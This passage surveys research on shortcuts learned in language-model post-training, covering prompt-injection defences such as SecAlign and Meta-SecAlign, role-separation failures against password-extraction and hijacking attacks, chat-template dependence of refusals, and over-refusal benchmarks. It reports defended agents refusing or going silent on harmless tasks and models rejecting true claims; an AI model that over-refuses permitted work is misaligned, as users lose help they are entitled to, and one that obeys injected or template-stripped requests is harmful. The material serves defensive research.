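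An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, normally receives at least two trusted messages. The system message describes the tools and the rules for using them, and the user message gives the task. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as banking and travel. The share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

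In one of these tasks, the system message assigns the model to a user named Emma Johnson and lists several rules, such as not guessing the current year. The user then asks the model to read a file of notices from her landlord and adjust her rent payment. The model hasn't opened the file yet, so the input contains no untrusted text. A model trained with every injection at the end failed by returning an empty response. A model trained with varied injection positions wrote that it first needed to read the file and called the right tool.

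The user's request appears in the same position as every injected instruction in training. A model that ignores the request has only the system message left, which contains rules but no task. This would explain the empty response.

To break the connection, the researchers put the injected instruction at the start of the data in 45% of the examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% contain a made-up answer, and the instruction stayed at the end because it has to follow that answer. The new version of the dinosaur example would ask about dinosaurs first and then describe the prime-number task, and the preferred response would still be the code.

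The test of this change used training responses written by the undefended model itself instead of the older responses in the original dataset. The table also includes the two versions with the older responses, which help show the effect of the position change alone. Utility is the share of harmless tasks completed. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro test knowledge and reasoning, and WASP tests web navigation.

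| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | AgentDojo utility | WASP utility | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AgentDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 62.2% | 50.0% | 67.7% | 14.7% |
| All at the end, older responses (SecAlign) | 6.2% | 45.9% | 46.0% | 65.4% | 0% |
| All at the end, the model's own responses | 15.5% | 48.6% | 38.9% | 59.9% | 0% |
| About half at the start, older responses | 15.5% | 48.6% | 50.5% | 68.1% | 0% |
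| About half at the start, the model's own responses (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5% | 59.5% | 48.0% | 67.6% | 1.9% |

When the training sets used the model's own responses, moving the injections raised AgentDojo utility from 15.5% to 84.5%, or from 15 tasks to 82. Nothing else differed between the two sets, so the position of the injections caused the change. GPQA rose from 38.9% to 48.0%, a difference of 18 questions out of 198, which could partly be chance. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so its rise from 59.9% to 67.6% is much stronger evidence. MMLU-Pro prompts put five worked examples before the real question, which may be why a habit of ignoring the last instruction also lowered scores there.

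Security fell only slightly, with attack success on AgentDojo rising from 0% to 1.9%, or about 18 of the 949 attack cases. The original 0% is weak evidence of security, because an agent that rarely acts on any request will also tend to ignore injected instructions.

The gain in utility also depended on the responses. With the older responses, randomising the position raised AgentDojo utility only from 6.2% to 15.5% and barely affected WASP. The end position and the older responses therefore both reduced utility, and fixing only one left most of the damage. A developer who tested randomised positions only with the older responses might have concluded that position hardly mattered.

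The final score of 84.5% is also well above the undefended model's 59.8%, and removing a shortcut learned in defence training can't explain that part of the gain. In the logs, the undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop. Both problems disappeared after training, but Chen and colleagues could not determine why. They found no such gain in other models. The full Meta-SecAlign recipe lowered AgentDojo utility by one to about two percentage points in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout. The relevant standard for a defence is preserving the model's original ability, which the recipe nearly did in all three.

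In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers repeated the user's request after each tool output, a common way to remind an agent of its task. Without the reminder, Meta-SecAlign completed 79.4% of the tasks, compared with 62.9% for the undefended model. The randomised model also resisted injections placed in the middle of news articles, a position absent from its training data.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested the repaired recipe separately by checking an agent's first action in each AgentDojo task, before any tool had returned text that could contain an injection. Undefended Llama-3-8B produced a valid action in 96.9% of the tasks, the StruQ version in 22.7% and the SecAlign version in 52.6%. Meta-SecAlign produced one in 94.8%, though on Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model. The results agree with the rent example, since most of the valid actions lost under the older defences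 had nothing to do with untrusted text.

The two older defences failed in different ways, however. SecAlign's failures were all refusals, while most of StruQ's were malformed outputs. A model that has learned to ignore the last instruction might refuse or stay silent, but it is less clear why it would produce malformed tool calls. StruQ's low score may therefore have another cause, such as a loss of formatting skills during fine-tuning. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of position, because Meta-SecAlign changed the training responses too.

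### Two harmless questions in one prompt

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for position effects without any system rules or tools. They joined two unrelated multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, such as MMLU or GPQA, asked the model to answer both, and scored each answer separately. Both questions were harmless, so a defended model had no reason to skip either.

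| Model and defence | MMLU, first question refused | MMLU, second question refused | GPQA, first question refused | GPQA, second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14.0% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6.0% | 74.0% |

For Llama-3 with StruQ, accuracy on MMLU was 60% on the first question and 5% on the second. Because the researchers paired the questions at random, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

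Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer from the response, so a model that answered only the first question counted as refusing the second. StruQ and SecAlign train models to behave similarly, using target responses that answer one instruction and leave out the other without mentioning it.

The Llama-3 prompts create a more serious problem. A system message asks for answers to both questions, but only the first is in the user's message. The second is in a separate field labelled "input", which holds untrusted data in Meta-SecAlign's format. If the defended models used that format, the two questions differed in both position and field. StruQ and SecAlign are supposed to ignore instructions in the data field, so a model could skip the second question by applying that rule too rigidly, without relying on position.

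Skipping the question is still a mistake, because the trusted system message tells the model to answer it, just as it might tell the model to translate a sentence in the data. But the training data contains many questions in the data field, added from other examples, that the model must leave unanswered, so the model has little basis for learning that a trusted instruction could require an answer to one. The 90% figure therefore shows that the defence can disable a legitimate use of the data field, but not that the model would skip a second question in the user's message.

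It is also unclear which fields held the instruction and the data when the defended Llama-3 models were trained. In the original SecAlign paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct received the instruction in the system message and the data in the user message. In that format, the first question would have been in the data field and the second in a field the model had never seen during training. The two questions were in different fields under either format, so the test does not isolate the effect of position.

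The Mistral prompts make a better test because both questions are in the same instruction block, with no field boundary between them. The SecAlign model left 1.1% of the first MMLU questions unanswered and 89.6% of the second. A rule based on order explains this difference more easily than one based on fields.

SecAlign's format for Mistral may even have encouraged such a rule. Only a blank space separates the instruction from the data, and blank spaces occur throughout any text, so a model trained with this format must rely almost entirely on order and content to tell where the data begins. Two consecutive questions look much like one of its training examples, in which the model should leave the second unanswered.

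The Mistral result also suggests that the learned rule applies to more than the very end of the input. The models usually skipped the second question even though it was not the last instruction in the prompt. It was followed by a request to analyse both questions and give the answers in a set format. The models seem to have learned to disregard everything after the first task, or at least to stop once they had answered it.

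Comparisons with the undefended models are less certain. The paper's main text says that all models were tested on both single and paired questions, but its appendix describes the undefended scores as results on single questions. If the appendix is right, the gap between the undefended and defended models includes any difficulty added simply by having a second question. Li and colleagues addressed this for one model, Mistral, by putting five MMLU questions into each of 173 prompts and comparing it with its StruQ version. The undefended model's response rate stayed steady across the five positions, while the defended model's dropped sharply from the second question on.

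The study did not retrain any model with the injections in other positions, so its results alone don't show that the training data caused the behaviour. The Meta-SecAlign ablation makes that explanation more plausible, although it used a different model and kind of task. Repeating the Llama-3 test with both questions in the user's message, and then with both in the data field, would separate the effects of position and field.

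### Telling system text from user text

Another approach is to test whether a model can tell the roles in a prompt apart. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that tests of injection defences usually put the hostile instruction in the untrusted role, so a model can pass by recognising hostile wording without distinguishing the roles.

They demonstrated this with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to give system instructions priority. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message or to the system message. A model that respects roles should refuse in the first case and comply in the second, because the system message has the authority to change its own rules. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the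 time in the first case and 99.2% in the second, compared with 100% and 74% before fine-tuning. The training had made the model less sensitive to the role, although its refusal rate in the first case looked excellent.

Wang and colleagues built a training set with no hostile wording, so that models could not memorise it. Each of its roughly 2,300 examples pairs a system instruction with a user message that could be either data or a request. In one example, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The target response is "Hypothetical". The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this set and tested it on real attacks from two online games, in which players try to extract a secret or get past a password check.

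The results improved considerably, but the model still failed on some easy attacks. In one, the system message asked for a password check, and the user's message asked for a grammar check of a short sentence. The model checked the grammar. Grammar checking resembled tasks that had appeared as system instructions in training, so the researchers suspected that the model identified trusted instructions by the type of task.

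To test whether the model relied on roles, they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. If it did, its responses should have changed, because the former data was now the instruction. The responses stayed largely the same. The model had learned which kinds of task to follow and applied that rule wherever the task appeared.

The researchers then added swapped examples to the training set, so that each type of task could appear in either role. The share of attacks the model handled correctly rose from 33% to 96% in one test and from 33% to 72% in another. The cause of the shortcut is fairly clear because the fix targeted one specific pattern, although the new examples also made the dataset larger.

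### Closeness to the start of the text

The corrected model had a second weakness. In both the training data and the tests, the system message contained only the main instruction. Real system messages often begin with general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant". When Wang and colleagues put such harmless remarks before the main instruction, the model often followed the user's attack instead. The same remarks had much less effect when placed after the main instruction.

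One experiment examined this with a simplified attack. The system message instructs the model to check for a password and reply "Yes" or "No", while the user's message is meant to make it begin its reply with some other word, so the probabilities of the possible first words can be compared directly. With no added remarks, the model resisted every attack. The share it resisted fell below 50% after the first few remarks and continued to fall gradually as more were added.

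The meaning of the added sentences could have caused this, so the researchers replaced them with meaningless blank tokens. The model again became less likely to follow the main instruction. Finally, the researchers left the text unchanged and altered only its position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. Giving the main instruction higher numbers, as though it began further from the start, had the same effect. This counterfactual pair is particularly clean because both inputs contain the same words in the same order.

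The model had apparently learned to give priority to the text closest to the start and to treat everything after it alike. When a general remark came first, the model gave the real system instruction no more weight than the user's message. The end-position shortcut in SecAlign instead leads the model to discount text at the end. Both shortcuts fit training data in which the trusted instruction always comes first and the untrusted text always comes last.

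Wang and colleagues think models learn such cues because the correct signals are weak. In their data, only the order of the messages and the special markers between them reliably separate the roles. The markers are rare in pretraining text, while earlier research suggests that models represent the first few tokens of an input very distinctly. This explanation fits the general account of simplicity bias, but it remains a hypothesis because the study did not measure how strong either signal is inside the model.

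### The position-ID repair

If the correct signal is too weak, a developer can strengthen it. Wang and colleagues did this by creating a gap in the position IDs between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. With their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, it has position

k + 1 + d

for a fixed number d. If the system message ends at position 8 and d is 512, the user's message begins at position 521 instead of 9. Within each message, the numbers still increase by one, so the model can read the words in their usual order. The gap marks every user token as belonging to a separate part of the input, however long the system message is.

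The researchers chose d by validation loss from five values between 64 and 1,024. The best value was 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma-2-9b-it, a second model used to check the results. The following table shows the share of attacks that Llama handled correctly. The attacks came from two games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust.

| Test | Before training | First dataset | First dataset plus swapped examples | First dataset with a position gap |
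|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The gap raised the score on the extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, but added only four points on the hijacking attacks. The score on the first test fell by five points, or about six of its 114 attacks. In Gemma, the gap raised the extraction score from 70% to 92% and the hijacking score from 37% to 50%, and made no difference on the other two tests, where the model was already close to perfect. Training the embeddings of the markers between the messages, a more obvious way to strengthen the signal, helped much less.

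For the shortcut based on the start of the text, the researchers combined the gap with the swapped examples and repeated the test in which general remarks precede the main instruction. Both models handled more attacks correctly with the gap than without it, and also did better than models trained on extra examples containing such remarks. The gap only slightly reduced performance on ordinary inputs. Llama's accuracy at checking passwords from honest users was 96% or 97%, depending on d, compared with 98% after standard fine-tuning.

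An attacker who can only write text would find this signal hard to imitate, because the software assigns the position IDs after it has identified the roles. The method requires control over how the model processes its input, and the software must have a way to identify trusted text. Randomising positions in the training data, by contrast, requires no change to the model's input format.

### Whether one repair is enough

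Wang and colleagues argue that developers can't achieve role separation by fixing one cue at a time. In their study, correcting the task-type shortcut led to a model with a position shortcut, and they expect new shortcuts to appear in any training setup. Developers can write counterexamples only for known cues, but strengthening the correct signal should make the model less dependent on all other cues, including unknown ones.

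Their results only partly support this argument. The position gap did better than extra training examples against the start-of-text shortcut but worse against the task-type shortcut, where it scored 62% to the examples' 96% on extraction attacks and 37% to their 72% on hijacking attacks. Adding swapped examples was the kind of specific fix warned about in the argument. Finding two shortcuts in succession also doesn't show that there will always be another. A third might be weaker or depend on inputs that rarely occur in use.

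Meta-SecAlign's success is the strongest evidence for fixes that target specific cues. Randomising the injected instruction's position corrected for one known cue. With this change and the new training responses, Llama-3.3-70B scored within three percentage points of the undefended model, or above it, on all eight utility tests, including agent tasks very different from the short requests in the training data. If many other harmful shortcuts had remained, some of them should have lowered these scores.

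The two studies are less opposed than they appear. Meta-SecAlign also gives untrusted data its own message type, so its training combines a clear signal for the correct rule with examples on which one wrong rule fails. It is also meant to preserve performance on practical tasks, which requires removing only the cues that cause errors on those tasks. Wang and colleagues want a model that respects roles however the text is arranged, even when an attacker chooses the arrangement. Good scores on a fixed set of benchmarks are much weaker evidence of that than of practical performance.

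In tests with stronger attacks, which used the model's weights to optimise the injected text, attackers succeeded in 47.1% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 53.8% against SecAlign and 98.1% without a defence. The remaining successes could be due to another shortcut, but the results don't show which features of the input the model relies on, so they can't confirm this.

After randomisation, injected instructions appear at both ends of the data, but the trusted instruction still comes before the data in every training example. A model could have learned to trust all instructions until the data begins and none afterwards. That rule would work for the rent request, which precedes any tool output, but it would fail in an application that puts a document before the user's question. A test with the trusted instruction only after the untrusted text would show whether the model relies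 on message type or on position.

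## Formatting, sentence patterns and chat templates

Format can become a cue even when no single dataset has an obvious flaw, because developers combine separate batches of data for post-training, the stages that turn a text-continuing model into an assistant. One batch might contain maths problems, another programming exercises, and a third requests that the model should refuse. Each batch keeps the layout and phrasing of its source. As with LongSafety, a format shared by every example in a batch becomes informative only when batches are mixed. It then indicates which batch a prompt came from, and therefore what kind of response is wanted.

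Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several odd habits of the chat model Tülu 3 to such batches. Tülu 3 is the research institute Ai2's version of Llama 3.1, and Ai2 has published all of the model's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples. The researchers used one automated tool to find misplaced behaviour and another to find training examples that resembled it. They point out that in older work on shortcuts an input such as a picture of a star has a correct label, whereas examples of a behaviour show when it should occur but rarely where it should stop.

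### Rejecting true inventions

CoCoNot, a batch in Tülu 3's training data, contains about 11,000 prompts where the model should push back against the user. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the target response corrects the mistake. After training, the model also rejected true premises in questions of the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

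These examples make up only about 0.03% of the fine-tuning data, but their share of the questions with the same form matters more. If nearly every question of the form "When did X invent Y?" is paired with a rejection, the model can predict the response from the form alone.

Murray and colleagues tested this by retraining models with different numbers of false-invention questions and of true ones with correct answers. Removing false-invention examples or adding true ones made the models reject fewer true claims. In every condition, the models still rejected over 90% of false claims, as intended. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also lowered the background rate of rejections. The models therefore seem to reject true claims partly because they link the question form to rejection and partly because they tend to contradict users in general.

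Putting other exchanges before the question lowered the rate of false rejections, even when those exchanges were themselves rejections. A model that was merely imitating those rejections would have rejected more. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the form only as a short question with nothing before it. Tests on isolated prompts may therefore overstate how often such false rejections occur in a product with a long system message.

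The invention case concerns accuracy more than harm, but another Tülu 3 case involves over-refusal. The fine-tuning data contains several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the model refused many different harmless questions about that phone. It probably did not refuse for lack of knowledge, since the phone came out in 2021 and Llama 3.1's training data runs to December 2023. The researchers found the examples with a keyword search and did not retrain the model without them, so the evidence for the cause is weaker than in the invention case.

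### Mathematical notation and answer length

The other Tülu 3 cases do not bear directly on safety, but they show the mechanism clearly. One involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In NuminaMath, a batch that makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other maths batches. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, appears in 65% of NuminaMath's responses. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it writes SymPy code in a conversation, it may also invent the output.

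Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another maths dataset without changing the problems. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the results it made up were often wrong. The habit remained after the model's last training stage, which rewarded correct answers to maths problems.

A second case involves batches for extracting information from a text, whose prompts contain phrases such as "You will be shown", a section labelled "Context:", and a request for a reply such as "YES" or "No". The researchers put this layout around 1,500 logical reasoning questions but left out the request for a short answer. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often shrinking to a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, showed little change in length or accuracy, so the layout didn't make the questions harder for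 every model. A benchmark in this layout would underestimate Tülu 3's reasoning. A safety benchmark could similarly overestimate a model's caution if its prompts resembled those in a batch of refusals.

The clearest causal evidence concerns a trivial habit, ending answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". Over 100,000 of the training examples link the phrase to such problems, and it appears in 93% of the responses to them. Models trained on the same examples without the phrase never used it. In models trained on mixtures, its frequency depended on the number of examples with and without the phrase. An imperfect correlation in the training data can therefore produce an occasional habit, which a developer might miss in a small test.

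### Later training and larger models

Ai2 released versions of Tülu 3 from after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Across these versions, the learned habits generally persisted, but sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker. Murray and colleagues found no rule that predicted which would happen. The models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had the same fine-tuning data, and all three clearly learned the correlations, though the smallest followed them most consistently.

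Preference training can also teach a model habits that appear only on particular kinds of prompt. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compared the preferred and rejected responses in Dolci, a preference dataset behind the Olmo models, to predict how a model's behaviour would change on such prompts, and the predictions correlated noticeably with the measured changes. In *predictive data debugging*, a related report from the interpretability company Goodfire, preference training on Dolci and on Tülu 3's data improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. This result shows that ordinary preference data can make models less safe, though it does not establish that format was responsible.

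Similar behavior appears in models whose training data is not public. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, answered "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In 20 trials per wording, it always rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The two questions have the same grammatical structure, so structure alone cannot be the trigger. Murray and colleagues suspect a training artifact, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

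### Part-of-speech templates

Grammatical structure can also contribute to a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied part-of-speech templates, sequences of word classes that recur in a dataset. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. The nonsense sentence "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" follows the same pattern, and a model answered "France" to both.

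Shaib and colleagues call a template τ spuriously predictive in a domain d, or subject area, when

P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

A template can be much more common in one domain than in the dataset as a whole. For example, if a sentence pattern accounts for 30% of geography questions but 1% of all questions, a model could use it to recognise geography questions.

To test whether models learn such links, the researchers built a dataset from Wikipedia facts. Each fact connects two entities through a relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its genre. They gave each relation its own sentence pattern and kept the wording neutral. In one country sentence, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They wrote two versions for each pattern, had Claude Sonnet produce the rest, and checked and corrected the results by hand.

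They then fine-tuned OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, on 21,606 examples. At test time, the model had to complete each fact in either the sentence pattern used for that fact's relation or a pattern borrowed from another relation. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same class, and wrote paraphrases with a different structure. The table shows accuracy for the instruction-tuned models, first with the fact's own pattern and then with a borrowed one.

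| Version of the sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words of the same class | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

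With the original wording, borrowing a pattern cut accuracy roughly in half, and the largest model lost the most. Substituting antonyms made almost no difference when the pattern was familiar, so the models' answers depended little on the stated relation between the two entities. But substituting random words reduced accuracy to 24% or less, even though the sequence of word classes stayed the same. The models must therefore have relied on some combination of structure and recognisable wording.

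The neutral wording also limits what the experiment shows about shortcuts. A person's name could be associated with a birthplace, an occupation or an employer, and a sentence that mentions only an "association" doesn't specify which. For subjects with several relations, the sentence pattern may have been the only indication of which answer the researchers wanted. The experiment shows that models can learn to use a pattern this way, but not that they would prefer it to a clear statement of the task.

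Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models, using a sentiment classification dataset from Tülu 3's training mix. When prompts were reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% on familiar templates and 48% on unfamiliar ones. But they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model will tend to do better on rewordings of questions it has already answered correctly, so part of the gap comes from how the templates were sorted. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, but the researchers could not confirm that it had trained on the dataset and call that result speculative. They also found that adding sentence patterns from unrelated training tasks could weaken a small model's refusals.

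### Intent, format and words

A chat template is a more uniform kind of format than the layouts in Tülu 3's batches. It consists of the special tokens and role markers that software wraps around each message before a model reads it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, studied its effect on refusals in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They divide a prompt X into

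X = (C, S), where S = S_fmt ∪ S_lex

C is the intent of the request, harmful or benign. S contains surface features that often accompany refusals in training data but do not determine the intent. S_fmt is the formatting from the template, and S_lex is the set of alarming words, such as "exploit". The division is conceptual, since no procedure can cleanly extract C from a prompt.

The formatting in this study has two layers. The first consists of markers for the beginning of the text, the user's message and the assistant's reply. The second is a system message that describes a conversation with an assistant and contains an instruction for the model to reason before answering. Removing both layers removes that instruction as well as the markers.

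Models generally refused harmful requests less often when the template was absent. Liu and colleagues measure this with the template gap, the safe-response rate with the template minus the rate without it, averaged over three benchmarks. Whether their safety training created the gap depends on the model. In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap was 1.2 and −1.3 points respectively before that training. It rose to 12.8 and 7.6 points after supervised fine-tuning, and to 6.5 and 11.7 after reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-4B, the gap was already 13.8 points before safety training and changed little, to 15.8 after fine-tuning and 13.5 after reinforcement learning, so most of that model's dependence on the template must have come from an earlier stage.

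Despite the gap, safety also improved on prompts without the template. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning raised the average safe-response rate from 46% to 90% with the template and from 45% to 77% without it. About three quarters of the improvement therefore carried over, so the model had not learned to refuse only when the template was present.

### Three phases of reinforcement learning

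Liu and colleagues then followed these measures during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes four responses, and another model scores them. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives response i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where rᵢ is its reward and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The researchers distinguish three phases:

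| Training steps | Reward | Over-refusal | Template gap | Interpretation by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Rises quickly | Rises | Widens | The model links the template to safe responses |
| 40–100 | Stays near its maximum | Continues to rise | Narrows | The model shifts to alarming words |
| Beyond 100 | Levels off near 1.0 | No separate trend described | No separate trend described | Gradient starvation |

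In the last phase, the policy-gradient loss, which pushes the model towards better-scoring responses, shrinks sharply. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model already gets nearly all the available reward from the two shortcuts, which leaves too little signal for it to learn about intent.

This account is an interpretation of training curves, and a simpler one also fits: the model may become steadily more inclined to refuse. Training uses templated prompts, so refusals would increase on those prompts first, widening the template gap. The tendency would then spread to bare prompts. Because nearly all harmful templated prompts would already receive safe responses, the gap could only narrow. Over-refusal would rise throughout. The curves would show the same phases even if the model never switched from relying on format to relying on words.

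The training data could encourage such a tendency. The researchers generated harmless prompts for reinforcement learning as part of their own repair method. Without those prompts, a model could earn full reward for safety by refusing everything, whatever features it used. Some of the early rise in reward could also come from learning the response format, because the reward is zero unless the response puts its reasoning inside the required tags.

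The weak signal after step 100 follows from the formula for the advantage. If the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are about 0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. If all four are 1, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. This would also happen with a model that judged intent perfectly. To demonstrate starvation, an experiment would have to show that the model learns more about intent when the competing cue is unavailable or less useful.

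### The simplified model behind the explanation

Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with a deliberately simplified calculation, which they present as intuition and not as a general proof. A linear model makes its prediction from intent C and surface features S:

Ŷ = θ_C C + θ_S S

They compare the consistency of the updates to the two weights with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared average gradient divided by the gradient's variance. If e is the error signal passed back from the loss, the gradient for a feature X is eX. Surface features vary little in this model, so their gradients are more consistent.

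For example, suppose e has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, independent of the features. If S is always 1, its ratio is 0.25/0.05 = 5. If C has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, its gradient has the same mean as that of S but a variance of 1.25. Its ratio is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the updates to the surface weight are 25 times as consistent by this measure.

Whether the model learns more than the surface feature depends on how much the target responses vary. Solutions to maths problems differ, so a nearly constant surface feature cannot predict them, and the remaining error keeps training the weight on the other feature. Refusals are much alike, so the surface feature can predict them almost perfectly, which leaves little error to train the weight on intent.

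The calculation works because S is nearly constant, and a constant feature acts like a fixed bias toward refusing. That bias can fit a dataset in which every response is a refusal, but not one in which harmful and harmless requests share a template and need different responses. The calculation therefore explains blanket refusal after one-sided training better than it explains a template shortcut in a balanced mixture.

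### Artifact or intended signal

Liu and colleagues treat template markers as spurious, while Wang and colleagues treat role markers as the correct signal and try to strengthen it. They differ because their tasks differ. A model should use markers to identify whether text comes from the system or the user, but not to judge whether the user's request is harmful.

A refusal can depend on both the content of the request and the chat template. Before post-training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and a dangerous request might be a line of dialogue in a novel. The template marks the text as a user's message and the next words as an assistant's reply, which indicates that the model should act as an assistant, as the developer intended. If harmful and harmless requests have the same template throughout training, the template cannot predict which ones to refuse, so it is not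 an artifact of the harm label. It would become one if, say, only the batch of refusals included a particular system message.

Research on internal activations is consistent with this role. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations at the markers introducing the assistant's reply carry a strong safety signal in several model families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. A simple linear classifier can use these activations to separate harmful content from harmless content. The markers are identical in both cases, so the difference in activations must come from the surrounding text. The model appears to gather information about harm at the markers, so removing them could disrupt this process even if the model recognises harm correctly.

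In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) draw a more critical conclusion from similar observations. They argue that models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region when deciding whether to refuse, and that this makes the safeguards fragile. Relying on a signal can be a weakness even when the developer intended the model to use it.

This weakness is more serious when users control the template. In an ordinary chat service, the provider's software adds the template to every message, but people who run an open-weight model can leave it out. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) also identifies text-completion interfaces, which let users work outside the usual chat structure, as a safety risk in commercial services. Developers who offer either kind of access have reason to want refusals that don't depend on the template, whether or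 not that dependence counts as a shortcut.

Testing the model on harmless requests could help distinguish the two explanations. If the template is a cue for refusal, removing it should make an over-cautious model answer more of them. If it mainly marks the assistant's role, removing it should also disrupt helpful answers, and the model should more often continue the user's text instead of replying to it.

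## Harmless words that trigger refusal

Harmful and harmless requests in training data differ in more than harm. Harmful prompts usually also mention ordinary objects and activities, and they often ask for help in an ordinary way. A model can learn to associate any of these features with refusal and then refuse harmless requests that share them.

### Older tests and current models

Researchers built XSTest in 2023 to catch such errors. It has 250 handwritten prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The other 200 prompts are unsafe lookalikes, so a model can't do well by answering everything. AIMS's *XSTest* page, part of a Stanford collection of benchmark data, covers 81 models and lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

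*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) automatically generated 80,000 harmless prompts that models might refuse. The benchmark also includes a set of toxic prompts and a subset called OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless prompts that even strong models tend to refuse. Because that subset is deliberately difficult, a model's refusal rate on it doesn't show how often the model refuses ordinary users.

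Developers now report very low over-refusal rates for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, gives results on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused 0% of them without a system message and 0.34% in the company's chat app, where a system message adds safety instructions. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response from 94.67% to 99.53%. Of the recent Claude models compared, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest over-refusal rates, at 0.59% without a system message and 1.54% in the app.

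These figures describe the model alone. Anthropic's separate classifiers, which block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, make more mistakes. Anthropic tuned them conservatively for the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and said that they sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the independent tester Vals AI recorded a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

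OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles unsafe ones more safely. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026) found that large models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4 over-refused health questions more than some smaller models did. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index for comparing models across developers. The index combines scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

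None of these scores shows why a model refused. To look for causes, researchers experiment on much smaller open models, whose training data they can control.

### How refusal spreads from harmful prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains over-refusal by the similarity between prompts. When a model takes a training step on a harmful prompt x with a refusal as the target, the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ changes by roughly

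ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on its parameters. If K is large, an update that makes the model refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′, whether or not x′ is harmful.

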